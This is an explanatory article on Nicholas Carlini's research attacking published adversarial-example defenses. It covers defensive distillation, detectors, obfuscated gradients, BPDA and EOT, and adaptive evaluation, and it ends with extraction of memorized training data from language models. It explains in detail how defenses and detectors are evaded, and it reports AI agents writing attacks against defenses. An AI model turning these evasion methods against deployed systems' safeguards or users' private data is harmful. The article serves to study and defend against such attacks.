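# Nicholas Carlini's attacks on AI defenses and the case for adaptive evaluation

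## Adversarial examples and Carlini's first attacks, 2016–2017

Nicholas Carlini is a computer-security researcher who tests claims that an AI system is safe by trying to break it. Carlini received a doctorate from the University of California, Berkeley, in 2018, then worked at Google Brain and later Google DeepMind. In 2025, as the programmer Simon Willison noted in *Career Update*, Carlini joined Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The claims Carlini tests usually concern a defense, a change to a model or system that should make attacks on it fail. Researchers propose a defense, run the known attacks against it, see them fail, and conclude that the model is robust. Carlini and a changing group of co-authors have spent a decade checking whether that conclusion holds. They began with image classifiers, and the first co-author was Carlini's doctoral adviser, David Wagner.

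### Adversarial examples, distances and bounds

An image classifier is a neural network that takes pixel values and outputs a probability for each class on a fixed list. In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported that a tiny, deliberate change to a picture could make such a network give a wrong answer, even one the attacker picked in advance. An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed in this way, often imperceptibly.

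*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (Carlini and Wagner, 2016) measures how small a change to an image is with the three distances then in use, taking pixel values from 0 to 1. L0 counts the pixels that differ. L2 is ordinary Euclidean distance, the square root of the summed squared changes. L∞ (L-infinity) is the largest change to any single pixel. Turning one pixel from black to white gives a distance of 1 on all three. Changing every pixel of a 28-by-28 greyscale image by 0.01 gives a distance of 784 in L0, 0.28 in L2 and 0.01 in L∞, and nobody would notice the change. Carlini and Wagner acknowledged that no such distance matches human perception perfectly.

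An evaluation also needs a threat model, which states what is assumed about an attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model, its weights and the defense. Carlini and Wagner assumed this access, partly because an attacker without it can often train a substitute model and attack that. An adaptive attack is designed against the particular defense under test, rather than ready-made.

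A classifier's robustness at a given image is the distance to the nearest adversarial example, which is usually intractable to compute. Finding an adversarial example at distance 2 gives an upper bound, because the nearest one can be no farther away than that. A failed search shows very little, since a better one might have succeeded. Only a mathematical proof gives a lower bound, a radius within which no adversarial example exists, and in 2016 every attempt at such a proof relied on approximations. Researchers therefore mostly tested defenses by attacking them, and a weak attack made a defense look more robust than it was.

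### Defensive distillation

In *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) proposed one of the most promising defenses of the time. They adapted distillation, a method for training a small network to imitate a large one, but kept the two networks the same size.

The trick lies in the last layer. A classifier first computes a raw score for each class, the logits, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities. With logits z and a constant T, the temperature, the probability of class i is

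e^(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ e^(zⱼ/T)

Ordinary networks use T = 1. A high temperature flattens the probabilities towards equality. Defensive distillation then takes four steps:

1. Train a network, the teacher, on the ordinary labels with T set high, for instance at 100.
2. Run the teacher over the training images at the same temperature and keep its probabilities as new "soft" labels. A badly written 7 might get 0.6 for "7" and 0.4 for "1".
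3. Train a second network of the same shape on the soft labels, again at temperature T.
4. Set the temperature back to 1 and use the second network.

Papernot and colleagues tested this with their own attack, which greedily picks up to 112 of the most influential pixels and changes each by a large amount. For each of 100 images, they tried to make the network predict each of the nine wrong classes. The attack's success rate fell from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Accuracy on normal images changed by less than 1.4 percentage points. In July 2016, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) reported that the defense also stopped the fast gradient sign method, a quick attack that shifts every pixel by the same small amount in the direction the gradient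 indicates.

Papernot and colleagues attributed the defense's effect to smoothing. The softmax's derivative contains a factor of 1/T, so for fixed logits a higher temperature makes the output less sensitive to each pixel. Step 4 removes that factor, but they expected the low sensitivity to remain in the weights. They left the formal analysis for later.

The logits do not stay fixed during training. The softmax divides them by 100, but the labels still require confident outputs, so the network learns logits about 100 times larger. Carlini and Wagner measured this on MNIST: the mean size of the logits (the sum of their absolute values) was 5.8 in an ordinary network and 482 in a distilled one. At test time the softmax no longer divides by 100, but the logits are still large.

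If the logits of two classes differ by 1.5, the less likely class has e^-1.5, or 0.22, times the probability of the other, a split of about 82% to 18%. Changing a pixel slightly moves these probabilities, so an attacker can see which way to change it. Multiplying the logits by 100 makes the ratio e^-150, or about 7 × 10^-66. The smallest positive number that 32-bit arithmetic can hold is about 1.4 × 10^-45, so the computer stores the lower probability as exactly 0. The gradient also rounds to 0, and an attacker who relies on it can no longer tell how to change the pixels. But multiplying all the logits by 100 does not change which of them is largest, so the same adversarial examples still fool the model.

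The original evaluation already showed signs of this. Papernot and colleagues ran their computations in 32-bit precision. On CIFAR-10 at temperature 100, 7,908 of 10,000 test images had a mean gradient below 10^-40, compared with 8 without distillation. They took this as evidence of a smoother model, but in hindsight it looks much more like the result of rounding. Carlini later helped describe the general form of this failure, obfuscated gradients, in which a defense makes gradients useless to an attacker without removing the adversarial examples.

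In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) repaired the old attack with two small changes. They divided the logits by T again before the softmax and simplified the rule for choosing pixels. The modified attack reached the intended wrong class on 96.4% of MNIST images, changing 4.7% of the pixels on average. It succeeded only 86% of the time on an undistilled network. They warned that this comparison was unfair because they had tuned the attack to distilled networks, but it gave no sign that distillation added security. Their three-page note already contained the case for adaptive evaluation, since they asked designers to work out why an attack fails on a new defense before being reassured by the failure, and to consider attacks aimed at that specific defense.

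Dividing the logits by T did not make the fast gradient sign method work against distillation, and Carlini and Wagner wrote that they could not explain why. *Why Blocking Targeted Adversarial Perturbations Impairs the Ability to Learn* (2019) later reported that a simple gradient-sign attack gets past distillation if it aims at a chosen class, and attributed its success to the targeting rather than to any sophistication in the attack. If so, breaking distillation did not require the elaborate attack for which Carlini became known.

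### The Carlini-Wagner attack

Carlini and Wagner also wanted that attack to be a strong, general method that anyone could use against a new defense. The version for L2 distance starts from the problem of finding, for a given image x and target class t, the closest image x′ that the network puts in class t, with every pixel between 0 and 1.

Gradient descent, the step-by-step downhill search that also trains neural networks, cannot use "the network puts x′ in class t" directly, because the condition is either true or false and has no slope. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a function of the logits Z:

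f(x′) = max( largest Z(x′)ᵢ with i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ )

Suppose the logit for "dog" is 9 and the logit for the target, "hummingbird", is 4. Then f is 5, and it falls smoothly as the hummingbird score catches up. The constant κ (kappa) is a confidence margin. At κ = 0 the function stops rewarding progress once the target draws level. At κ = 20 it goes on until the target leads by 20. The attacker then minimizes a single sum:

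‖x′ − x‖² + c · f(x′)

The squared distance keeps the change small, f pulls the image towards the target class, and c sets the balance between them.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven candidates for f and found a threefold difference in quality between the best and the worst. Cross-entropy, the standard training loss and the usual suggestion in earlier papers, performed worst. With a loss built on probabilities, the gradient was around 2^-20 near the original image and 2^-1 near the adversarial example. A c large enough to start the search is therefore about half a million times too large by the end, and the search moves toward the target class regardless of distance. Logits change far more evenly. Using them also gets around distillation, because if every logit becomes 100 times larger, f does too (at κ = 0), and dividing c by 100 restores the original problem.

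To keep pixels between 0 and 1, Carlini and Wagner wrote the image as x′ = ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w. Since tanh always lies between −1 and 1, any w gives a valid image, whereas clipping pixels at the limits can leave the search stuck in a flat region. They used binary search to find the smallest c that works. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the image hardly changes; if it is too large, the attack succeeds but changes the image more than necessary. They lowered c after each success and raised it after each failure, for 20 rounds of up to 10,000 steps each.

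Carlini and Wagner's L0 attack ran their L2 attack repeatedly, freezing the pixel that contributed least each time, until it could no longer find an adversarial example. For L∞, they penalized any change above a threshold and kept lowering the threshold.

On distilled networks all three attacks succeeded on 100% of images. The mean distortion, for target classes picked at random, was as follows.

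| Distance | MNIST, undistilled | MNIST, distilled | CIFAR-10, undistilled | CIFAR-10, distilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 16 | 19 | 13 | 15 |
| L2 | 1.76 | 2.2 | 0.33 | 0.60 |
| L∞ | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.013 | 0.023 |

Carlini and Wagner concluded that distillation "added almost no value". That is fair for MNIST. They also trained MNIST networks at temperatures from 1 to 100 and found no relation between temperature and the distance to an adversarial example (a correlation of −0.05), although the older attack failed more often as the temperature rose. On CIFAR-10, distillation raised the L2 distortion by about 80% and the L∞ distortion by nearly as much, so it did make attacks harder by this measure. In absolute terms, it hardly helps. Spread evenly over the 3,072 colour values of a CIFAR-10 image, the perturbation grows from about 1.5 to about 2.8 brightness levels out of 255, which is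 still invisible. But "almost no value" understates a near-doubling, and the temperature experiment covered only MNIST, so it does not account for the increase on CIFAR-10.

Carlini and Wagner then broke distillation a second time without using the distilled network's gradients. Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image made to fool one model also fools another. An attacker can therefore attack an ordinary network and try the results on the defended one. An example that fools the first model by a wider margin κ is more likely to fool the second. Between two ordinary MNIST networks, each trained on half the data, the transfer rate climbed steadily with κ and came close to 100% at about κ = 20. From an ordinary network to a distilled one, it came close to 100% at κ = 40. Distillation again made the attack somewhat harder but did not stop it. Because a transfer attack does not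 need the defended model's gradients, it can expose a defense that has only broken them. On a slide for their conference talk, *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, Carlini and Wagner wrote that "robustness against weak attacks is useless." They asked designers to test defenses with both a transfer attack and a strong direct attack.

In *Extending Defensive Distillation*, Papernot and McDaniel (2017) largely accepted the criticism of their defense. They wrote that it "can now be evaded" and named the same two weaknesses, its ruined gradients and its vulnerability to transferred attacks. Their revised version kept the temperature at 1 throughout and gave the network an extra "outlier" class for inputs far from its training data. It withstood many small perturbations on MNIST, the only dataset they tried, but the Carlini-Wagner attack still succeeded in a range of settings,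 and they called the evaluation preliminary.

### Ten ways of detecting adversarial examples

Classifying adversarial examples correctly was proving very hard, so by 2017 some researchers had settled for the smaller goal of detecting and rejecting them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) tested ten detection methods from seven papers against three attackers with different amounts of knowledge. The first did not know a detector existed. The second knew everything about the detector, including its parameters. The third knew the detection method and how the defender had trained it, but without its parameters had to build a substitute.

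The unaware attacker ran the Carlini-Wagner attack on the undefended classifier. Any detector should pass this test, but six of the ten did much worse on it than their designers had believed. Jan Hendrik Metzen and colleagues had attached a detector to the inner layers of a network, and it caught 99% of adversarial examples from older, simpler attacks. Against the stronger attack, the best version Carlini and Wagner could train caught 81% and wrongly flagged 28% of natural images. A statistical test that compares whole batches of images detected no difference between adversarial and natural images on CIFAR-10, even with 10,000 images. Reuben Feinman and colleagues had proposed scoring how typical an image looks for its class, but on CIFAR-10 the adversarial version scored as more typical than the original 80% of the time.

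A method from Dan Hendrycks and Kevin Gimpel did work on MNIST. It looked for unusual activity in the later principal components of an image, the directions in which the training images vary least. Carlini and Wagner traced this activity to the pixels at the image's border. MNIST digits sit in the middle of the frame, so these pixels are nearly always exactly 0, and the method was detecting the slight changes that ordinary attacks make to them. The difference disappeared on CIFAR-10, and on MNIST an attacker who knows about the border can leave those pixels unchanged.

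For the fully informed attacker, Carlini and Wagner wrote a new loss for each detector that is low only when the image fools both the classifier and the detector. Zhitao Gong and colleagues, for example, had trained a separate network to output a positive score for adversarial images and a negative one for natural images. Carlini and Wagner treated "adversarial" as an eleventh class. To get its logit, they added one to the detector's score and multiplied the result by the largest ordinary logit, so the eleventh class has the highest logit exactly when the detector flags the image. They ran the usual attack on this eleven-class network and succeeded every time, with a mean L2 distortion of 2.31 on MNIST, compared with about 2.05 with no defense. A defense that blurred each image before classifying it was even easier to break. They treated the blur as the network's first layer and attacked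 the combined network, with no increase in distortion.

The hardest detector to fool was another proposal from Feinman and colleagues, which runs the classifier many times with some neurons randomly switched off (dropout) and rejects any image on which the answers vary too much. When Carlini and Wagner tried the eleven-class trick, the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. If they had stopped there, the defense would have looked partly successful, even though the attack was already white-box and adaptive. They found that the detector's measure of variation is built on probabilities, so once again no single value of c suited the whole search. They dropped the trick, fixed a set of random dropout settings, and searched for an image that fooled the network under all of them at once. This worked 98% of the time. The distortion on CIFAR-10 rose fivefold but was still invisible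 to a viewer, and Carlini and Wagner called this the only one of the ten defenses that was "not completely broken".

By their count, five of the ten detectors added no robustness against the informed attacker, three added a little, and two helped only on simple datasets. I think the dropout case is the study's most valuable result, because it shows how much a test's outcome depends on the skill and patience of whoever runs it. A first adaptive attack can fail for reasons as superficial as those that made the ready-made attacks fail.

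Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) later explained in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, a set of guidelines for testing defenses, that the study had included the unaware attacker only to show that some defenses failed even against it. The guidelines expressed regret for "not making this explicit" and discouraged others from citing the study to justify testing against such a weak attacker.

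### Carlini's view five years on

Carlini and Wagner first sent their 2016 attack paper to a European security conference, where reviewers rejected it, commenting that it had "no real insights". It later became one of the most cited papers in computer security. In *Reflecting on "Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks"*, Carlini (2022) attributed this success mostly to luck and timing.

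In Carlini's view, the paper was right to use gradient descent. Other researchers were then inventing clever heuristics for choosing which pixels to change. These worked on undefended networks, but attacking a defended one is at least twice as hard, and someone who needs all their ingenuity for the basic attack has none left for adapting it. Gradient descent is simple and well understood, so it is easier to adapt to a defense.

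By the same standard, the attack was too complicated. The tanh substitution, the 20 rounds of binary search and the 10,000 steps each gave something like a 5% improvement, but together they made the method slow and hard to follow. A later paper by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues used plain projected gradient descent, which takes a step along the gradient, pulls the image back inside the permitted distance, and repeats. Carlini called this "simpler, and as a result, better", and thought he and Wagner should have done it themselves.

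He also regretted that the paper dealt only with small perturbations without explaining why. Many real attackers can alter an input heavily, or make up a new one, as long as the classifier gets it wrong. Researchers study small perturbations because the limit makes the attack harder, so an attacker who succeeds under it could also succeed without it. Carlini thought the paper should have given this reason and should have encouraged others to look for better measures of distance, which the field had still not done very well by 2022.

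## Breaking published defenses and writing rules for testing them, 2018–2024

By the end of 2017, most researchers who proposed a defense knew to test it with a strong gradient-based attack, and defenses that seemed to survive such attacks soon appeared. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), Athalye, Carlini and Wagner found that most of the defenses they examined relied on obfuscated gradients, as defensive distillation had. They identified three ways that gradients become obfuscated and developed an attack technique for each.

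### Three ways to lose a gradient

*Shattered gradients* come from an operation that has no useful slope, such as rounding. Suppose a defense rounds every pixel to the nearest tenth to try to remove small perturbations. Pixels at 0.53 and 0.54 both become 0.5, so moving from one value to the other does not change the output. The gradient is therefore 0, and gradient descent stays where it started.

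The remedy is backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). Software computes a gradient in two passes: a forward pass that produces the output, and a backward pass that multiplies together the slopes of all the operations along the way. The attacker keeps the rounding in the forward pass but replaces it in the backward pass with a smooth function that behaves similarly. Rounding returns almost the number it received, so the identity function, with a slope of 1, will do. For a classifier f and a rounding step g, the attacker uses

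∇f(g(x)) ≈ ∇f, evaluated at the point g(x)

Suppose the score of a wrong class rises by 4 per unit of brightness at the pixel. The true gradient through the defense is 4 × 0 = 0. The approximate gradient is 4 × 1 = 4, so the attacker brightens the pixel. Three steps of 0.01 take it from 0.53 to 0.56, which rounds to 0.6. The classifier's input has now changed by 0.1, over three times the change the attacker made, and the wrong class gains about 0.4. A pixel at 0.50 would still round to 0.5 after the same three steps. The approximation is therefore often wrong about single pixels, but over many pixels and steps it is right often enough for the attack to work.

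*Stochastic gradients* come from defenses that randomize the network or the image. A gradient computed for one random draw may be useless for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) attacks these defenses using the average gradient over many draws. This is valid because the gradient of an average equals the average of the gradients. Cihang Xie and colleagues had proposed resizing and padding each image at random, and reported 32.8% accuracy under their strongest attack. They dismissed an attack over many more random choices as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues used EOT to reduce the accuracy to 0%, even when an attack had to fool the classifier ten times out of ten to count as successful.

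*Vanishing or exploding gradients* appear when a defense runs a long loop before classifying, for instance to replace the image with a similar but more natural-looking one. Multiplying slopes through hundreds of steps gives a number that is either close to zero or enormous. The attacker can remove the loop from the calculation by reparameterization, which means writing the image as x = h(z), where h is a differentiable function whose outputs the loop doesn't change, and searching over z.

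Reparameterization worked less well than the other two techniques. A defense called Defense-GAN replaces each image with the closest picture that a generative network can produce. Athalye and colleagues found adversarial examples among the network's own pictures, which a perfect version of the defense would have left unchanged. The real version searched imperfectly and altered these pictures, so the team used BPDA instead, which succeeded 45% of the time.

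### Nine defenses from one conference

To see how common the problem was, Athalye and colleagues took every defense accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference, that claimed white-box robustness without offering a mathematical proof. There were nine. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. Six of those fell completely and Defense-GAN fell partly, always within the threat model that the original paper had set. Some of the gaps were very large:

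| Defense | Dataset | Designers' robust accuracy | Under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (pixels as rows of 0s and 1s) | CIFAR-10 | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training | CIFAR-10 | 80% | 30% |
| Input transformations, including rounding | ImageNet | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend (moves the image towards a more probable one) | CIFAR-10 | 46% | 9% |

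The two defenses without obfuscated gradients both used adversarial training, which means attacking the network during training and teaching it the right answers for the resulting images. In the version by Aleksander Mądry and colleagues, the network's weights θ minimize the loss at the worst perturbation δ within a limit ε:

min over θ of the average of [ max over |δ| ≤ ε of loss(x + δ, y) ]

Projected gradient descent, the plain iterative attack described earlier, finds an approximate answer to the inner problem. The network that Mądry's group trained with it kept a modest 47% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 when the attacker could change each pixel by up to 0.031, or about 8 brightness levels out of 255. The attacks could not reduce its accuracy below what the group had claimed. Thermometer encoding made adversarial training less effective, because its designers had trained the network against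 an attack too weak to make it much more robust.

Athalye and colleagues left out two certified defenses, which come with a proven lower bound on robustness. Such a proof covers only the images checked, and in 2019 the certified radii were far smaller than the estimated robustness of the best unproven defenses. In the slides for a 2022 talk, *A crisis in adversarial machine learning*, Carlini changed the emphasis somewhat by naming certified robustness on ImageNet as the field's most surprising result.

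### The argument for adaptive evaluation

Carlini and eight co-authors made a general argument from this experience in their 2019 guidelines. The co-authors included Mądry and Nicolas Papernot, a co-inventor of defensive distillation.

The argument starts from the requirement that a robustness claim be falsifiable, which means it must specify a threat model. An example is the claim that a model keeps 90% accuracy when a fully informed attacker may change each pixel by at most 0.031. Without such a restriction, "this model is robust" can't be tested, because an attacker can always repaint the whole image. Anyone attacking the defense must stay within the stated limit.

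The guidelines also assume that the attacker knows how the defense works, a rule known as Kerckhoffs' principle that cryptographers have followed since the nineteenth century. Designs leak, and a defense that depends on a secret design fails when that happens. A defender may still keep a small secret, like an encryption key, if it is easy to replace and nobody can work it out by querying the system.

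Within those terms, robustness means that no attack succeeds, so a defender has to rule out every attack, including those nobody has invented yet. Running existing attacks does little to show this, because their inventors tuned them to earlier models and a new defense can easily make them fail by accident. This is why designers are expected to try as hard as they can to break a defense once they have finished it.

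Carlini (2018), in *Recommendations for Evaluating Adversarial Example Defenses*, used a toy cipher to show that a defense can stop an existing attack without being secure. Rot-13 shifts each letter 13 places, and anyone can undo it by shifting back. Rot-14 defeats that attack but is no more secure. Carlini considered the problem of stopping existing attacks already solved, since over a hundred papers had done it.

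Much of the guidelines' practical advice consists of checks for faulty attacks. Most of these checks use simple reasoning about what a stronger attacker must be able to do.

| Check | Reason |
|---|---|
| An attack with many steps beats one with a single step | If it does worse, the search has probably got stuck |
| Allowing a larger change never lowers the success rate | Every example within the smaller limit also lies within the larger one |
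| With no limit on the change, the attack always succeeds | The attacker could swap in a picture of something else |
| White-box attacks beat attacks that ignore the gradient | A white-box attacker can ignore it too; if that helps, the gradient is misleading |
| Random noise finds nothing that the gradient attack missed | Blind search should not outdo informed search |
| Doubling the number of steps changes nothing | If it helps, the search had not finished |
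| The attack works once the defense is switched off | If it fails even then, the attack itself is broken |

In *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025), a study of adversarial attacks in voting, one of these checks exposed a problem with an attack. With unlimited changes allowed, the attack should have reduced a classifier's accuracy to 0%, but accuracy remained at 16%. The researchers concluded that the gradients were misleading and worked to improve the attack.

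The guidelines also recommend that evaluators count success separately for each input. Suppose attack A fools the model on images 1 to 50 of a set of 100, and attack B fools it on images 51 to 100. Each attack alone leaves 50% accuracy, so a paper that reports the worse result will report 50%. A real attacker would try both attacks on every image and succeed on all 100, so the robust accuracy is 0%. If a correct answer scores 1 and a wrong answer 0, robust accuracy is the mean over inputs of the minimum over attacks. Averaging over inputs first and then taking the minimum over attacks can overstate the defense's robustness.

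Carlini and colleagues wrote that their checklist is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a good evaluation. A useless defense could meet every item, while Mądry's adversarial training, among the strongest defenses they knew, did not. The checklist covered mistakes that had already fooled someone, and they expected future mistakes to be different.

### Thirteen defenses that should have been better

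A year later Carlini joined Florian Tramèr, Wieland Brendel and Mądry to find out whether evaluations had improved. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen recent defenses from the top machine-learning conferences, chosen for variety. Ten of the thirteen papers had tried an adaptive attack, according to Carlini's *Are adversarial example defenses improving?* (2020), but all thirteen defenses still did much worse than claimed. Twelve of the teams acknowledged that the attacks worked, and the other never replied.

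The k-winners-take-all defense was designed to disrupt the gradients that attackers use. In each layer of the network, it kept only the k largest activations and set the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which activations are kept, so the loss jumps abruptly, and the gradient describes the loss only in a very small region around the image. The designers reported accuracy under attack of 13.1% for an ordinarily trained network and 50.0% with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues estimated the average slope around each image from 20,000 randomly perturbed copies, which smooths out the jumps. After 100 steps of their attack, the accuracies were 0% and 0.16%.

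*The Odds are Odd* tries to detect adversarial examples by adding random noise to an image and measuring how the logits shift, since adversarial examples react unusually to noise. Its claimed detection rate was 71.4%. Tramèr and colleagues split the detector's score into two parts, one that is high if noise often changes the predicted class and one that is high if the model is abnormally confident. This explained why the detector caught both the Carlini-Wagner attack and projected gradient descent. The Carlini-Wagner attack looks for the smallest change, so its images lie close to a class boundary, and noise often changes their predicted class. Projected gradient descent raises the model's confidence in the wrong class as far as it can, which makes that confidence abnormally high.

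To evade the detector, Tramèr and colleagues took a natural image of another class and searched for a perturbation that gave the attacked image the same logits. The detector caught 17% of the resulting images. When they also averaged over the random noise, it caught none, even though it mistakenly flags some natural images.

Averaging over 20,000 copies would not have addressed the overconfidence this detector detects, and copying logits does not help with abrupt changes in the loss. Tramèr and colleagues found several recurring themes, such as attacking the whole defense at once and choosing a simpler loss, but no single strategy that would have worked on all thirteen defenses. They concluded that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated".

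### Can a standard test replace the attacker?

Reviewers for NeurIPS 2020, which accepted the study, challenged that conclusion. In the reviews published with the paper, two of the three pointed to AutoAttack, a tool by Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein that runs four different attacks with no settings to tune. They questioned the need to craft attacks by hand if AutoAttack could catch most bad defenses. One reviewer also complained that the study broke every defense with known techniques.

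In its reply to the reviewers, the team reported that AutoAttack left k-winners-take-all with 19% accuracy, while the tailored attack left it with 0%. AutoAttack also did not apply to much of the sample, since five of the thirteen defenses were detectors and one protected a speech recognizer. The team regarded its use of known techniques as the main finding, because it showed that designers already had the tools they needed and were not using them well. Both reviewers accepted the comparison with AutoAttack. The team also conceded that adversarial training usually needs no tailored attack, because it changes only how the network learns and adds nothing at test time that would interfere with gradients.

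This explains why a standard test works for RobustBench, a public leaderboard that ranks models by their accuracy under AutoAttack. Nearly all of its models use adversarial training. The test is much less reliable for a defense with unusual parts. In 2024, the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, a top computer-security conference, accepted a paper on such a defense.

Sabre is a defense that filters each image before classifying it. Its designers ran AutoAttack and reported that only 11% of the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded. In *(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024*, Carlini (2024) pointed to results in the Sabre paper that could not be true. The paper reported over 60% accuracy on MNIST when an attacker could change each pixel by 0.5. A change that large can turn every image into the same solid grey, and no classifier can sort identical images into ten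 classes with more than 10% accuracy. The paper also reported higher accuracy under attack than without one.

*Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024) showed that Sabre had appeared robust because of a single line of code in its evaluation. The line applied BPDA, a technique for attacking through a filter that has no usable gradient. Sabre's filter did have one, and BPDA replaced it with a bad approximation. This obfuscated the gradients, the problem Carlini had helped invent BPDA to expose. Removing the line and running the attack for enough steps reduced robust accuracy to 0%.

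Sabre's designers released three more versions of the code, one of which added a rounding step whose gradient pointed away from the adversarial examples. Carlini broke each version with another tiny edit, the last time by inserting a minus sign that reversed the attack's direction. On MNIST, the second version held attackers to a 21% success rate, but Carlini traced this to the rounding of pixels to black or white, which was a better defense without Sabre.

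The designers answered that they had understood "adaptive" to mean choosing the best of several existing attacks for each image, and that inventing an attack on their own defense was outside the paper's scope. They accepted the grey-image argument in theory but said a given attack might not find such an image. Attacks can indeed miss such images, which is why a failed attack is poor evidence of robustness.

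Attackers also make mistakes of this sort. In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024), Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues, including Carlini, cut that defense's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 62% to 11%. An earlier version of their report had a bug that made the perturbations ten times larger than the defense allowed. They fixed the bug and revised their claims.

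### Who has time to break everything?

Hand-made attacks take a long time to develop. For the ICLR 2018 study, Athalye and colleagues spent five times longer rebuilding the defenses than attacking them. According to the 2019 guidelines, about one paper re-examined old defenses for every ten that proposed new ones. By 2024 Carlini had broken over 30 published defenses and was offering to buy dinner for anyone who broke the next one before he did.

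Language models already make the 2020 verdict that nobody can automate adaptive attacks look too strong. In *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 51 working implementations of real defenses and asked AI agents to read each paper and its code and write an attack. Unlike a fixed suite such as AutoAttack, an agent can study a defense and design an attack for it. The benchmark also included 24 tidy versions of defenses that Carlini and a colleague had written as teaching exercises. In the later conference version, the strongest combination of agents broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defenses. Those models are well over a year old, so 37% is probably a low estimate of what agents can do today.

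### What changed, and how robust image classifiers are now

Tramèr and colleagues put the share of defenses tested adaptively at close to zero in 2017, a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020, and gave the community's guidelines part of the credit. Only four of the nine ICLR 2018 defenses had complete public code when Athalye and colleagues wrote their paper, whereas all thirteen teams in the 2020 study published theirs or supplied it on request. The quality of the attacks improved less. Carlini wrote that the 2020 defenses failed in much the same way as those of 2018, despite long arguments in their papers that they did not. He blamed a shortage of expert reviewers and researchers' incentives, since someone who breaks their own defense after six months of work has nothing to publish.

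Robustness has risen slowly. Bunzel (2026) reviewed 186 RobustBench models in *VanillaBench*. The best one on CIFAR-10 keeps 75.3% accuracy against changes of 8 brightness levels, which are hard to see, up from 47% in 2018. It classifies 93.6% of unaltered images correctly, while the best ordinary model manages 99.5%, so the robust model makes roughly thirteen times as many mistakes on these images. On ImageNet, where the permitted change is half as large, 30 robust models average 47% accuracy under attack and 73% without one.

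Those numbers cover only small changes, so it is fair to ask whether they matter outside the laboratory. The 2019 guidelines called this threat model "highly limited" but defended it as a precise exercise, because a model that fails here will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. Carlini later repeated this argument. In *Position*, Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), again including Carlini, likewise called robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient, and described even this "toy" problem as largely unsolved. The inference to real systems is stronger when an attacker controls the exact pixels, as with an uploaded picture, than when the image comes from a street camera and the attacker can't set each pixel exactly. By 2022, Carlini shared some of the doubt about whether such results matter in practice. In slides for a talk that year, he asked who the adversary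 even was and called for more attacks and defenses on practical systems.

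## Extracting training data from language models, 2018–2026

The adversary is easier to identify in privacy research than in research on image classifiers. Language models learn from text that other people wrote, sometimes including private messages, and anyone who can query a model might recover some of it. Researchers had long known this was possible in principle, but Carlini said leaks were mostly "something theory people say could happen, because math says so." From 2018, he and a series of co-authors tested the risk as they had tested defenses, by trying to extract training data and counting what they recovered.

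### Planted secrets

Memorization means that a model stores particular training text that someone can later extract. In a first test for *The Secret Sharer* (2018), Carlini, Liu and colleagues added one sentence containing a social security number to 5 megabytes of financial news and trained a small network on it to predict the next character. When they typed the start of the sentence and the first few digits, the network filled in the rest. It had only about 600,000 parameters, too few to memorize the whole text.

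To measure the effect, they planted canaries, random strings such as "The random number is 281265017", in the training data. They then computed how likely the trained model found the canary, compared it with the other strings that could have stood in its place, and ranked them. The exposure of a canary is

log₂(number of possible strings) − log₂(rank of the canary)

There are a billion nine-digit numbers, and log₂ of a billion is about 29.9. A canary at rank 1 has an exposure of 29.9 − 0 = 29.9 bits. At rank 1,000 the exposure is 29.9 − 10.0 = 19.9 bits, and halfway down the list it is 1 bit. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses an attacker needs. The comparison with unplanted strings is essential, since a model may assign high probability to a phrase just because it is ordinary English.

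Scoring a billion strings is slow, so the team usually scored a sample and fitted a curve to it. This estimate of exposure can exceed 29.9 if the canary is far more probable than the other strings. They also checked that high exposure meant the canary could be extracted. Their search algorithm built the number digit by digit, always extending the most probable partial string, and needed about 100,000 queries instead of a billion. It recovered the canary every time the estimated exposure was above 33 and never when it was below 31.

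The team trained networks on the emails of individual employees of Enron, the bankrupt energy company, and extracted three of the ten credit-card and social security numbers they looked for. Google's Smart Compose, which suggests sentence endings in Gmail and was trained on millions of users' emails, memorized much less. A canary that occurred once in a billion sequences left no measurable trace, and even 10,000 copies raised the exposure only to 10.

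The usual remedies for overfitting, in which a model does much better on its training data than on new data, did not help. Exposure peaked at about the point where the network did best on new text, so stopping the training early would not have prevented it. Differential privacy did work. This is a mathematical guarantee that adding or removing one training example hardly changes what a training procedure is likely to produce. For two datasets D and D′ that differ in one example, and any set S of possible resulting models, a procedure A must satisfy

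Pr[A(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] + δ

where δ is tiny and a smaller ε (epsilon) gives stronger privacy. At ε = 0.65, the strictest setting the team tried, one person's data can make any outcome at most about 1.9 times as likely, apart from δ. The training procedure achieves this by capping the influence of each example on the network's weights and adding random noise.

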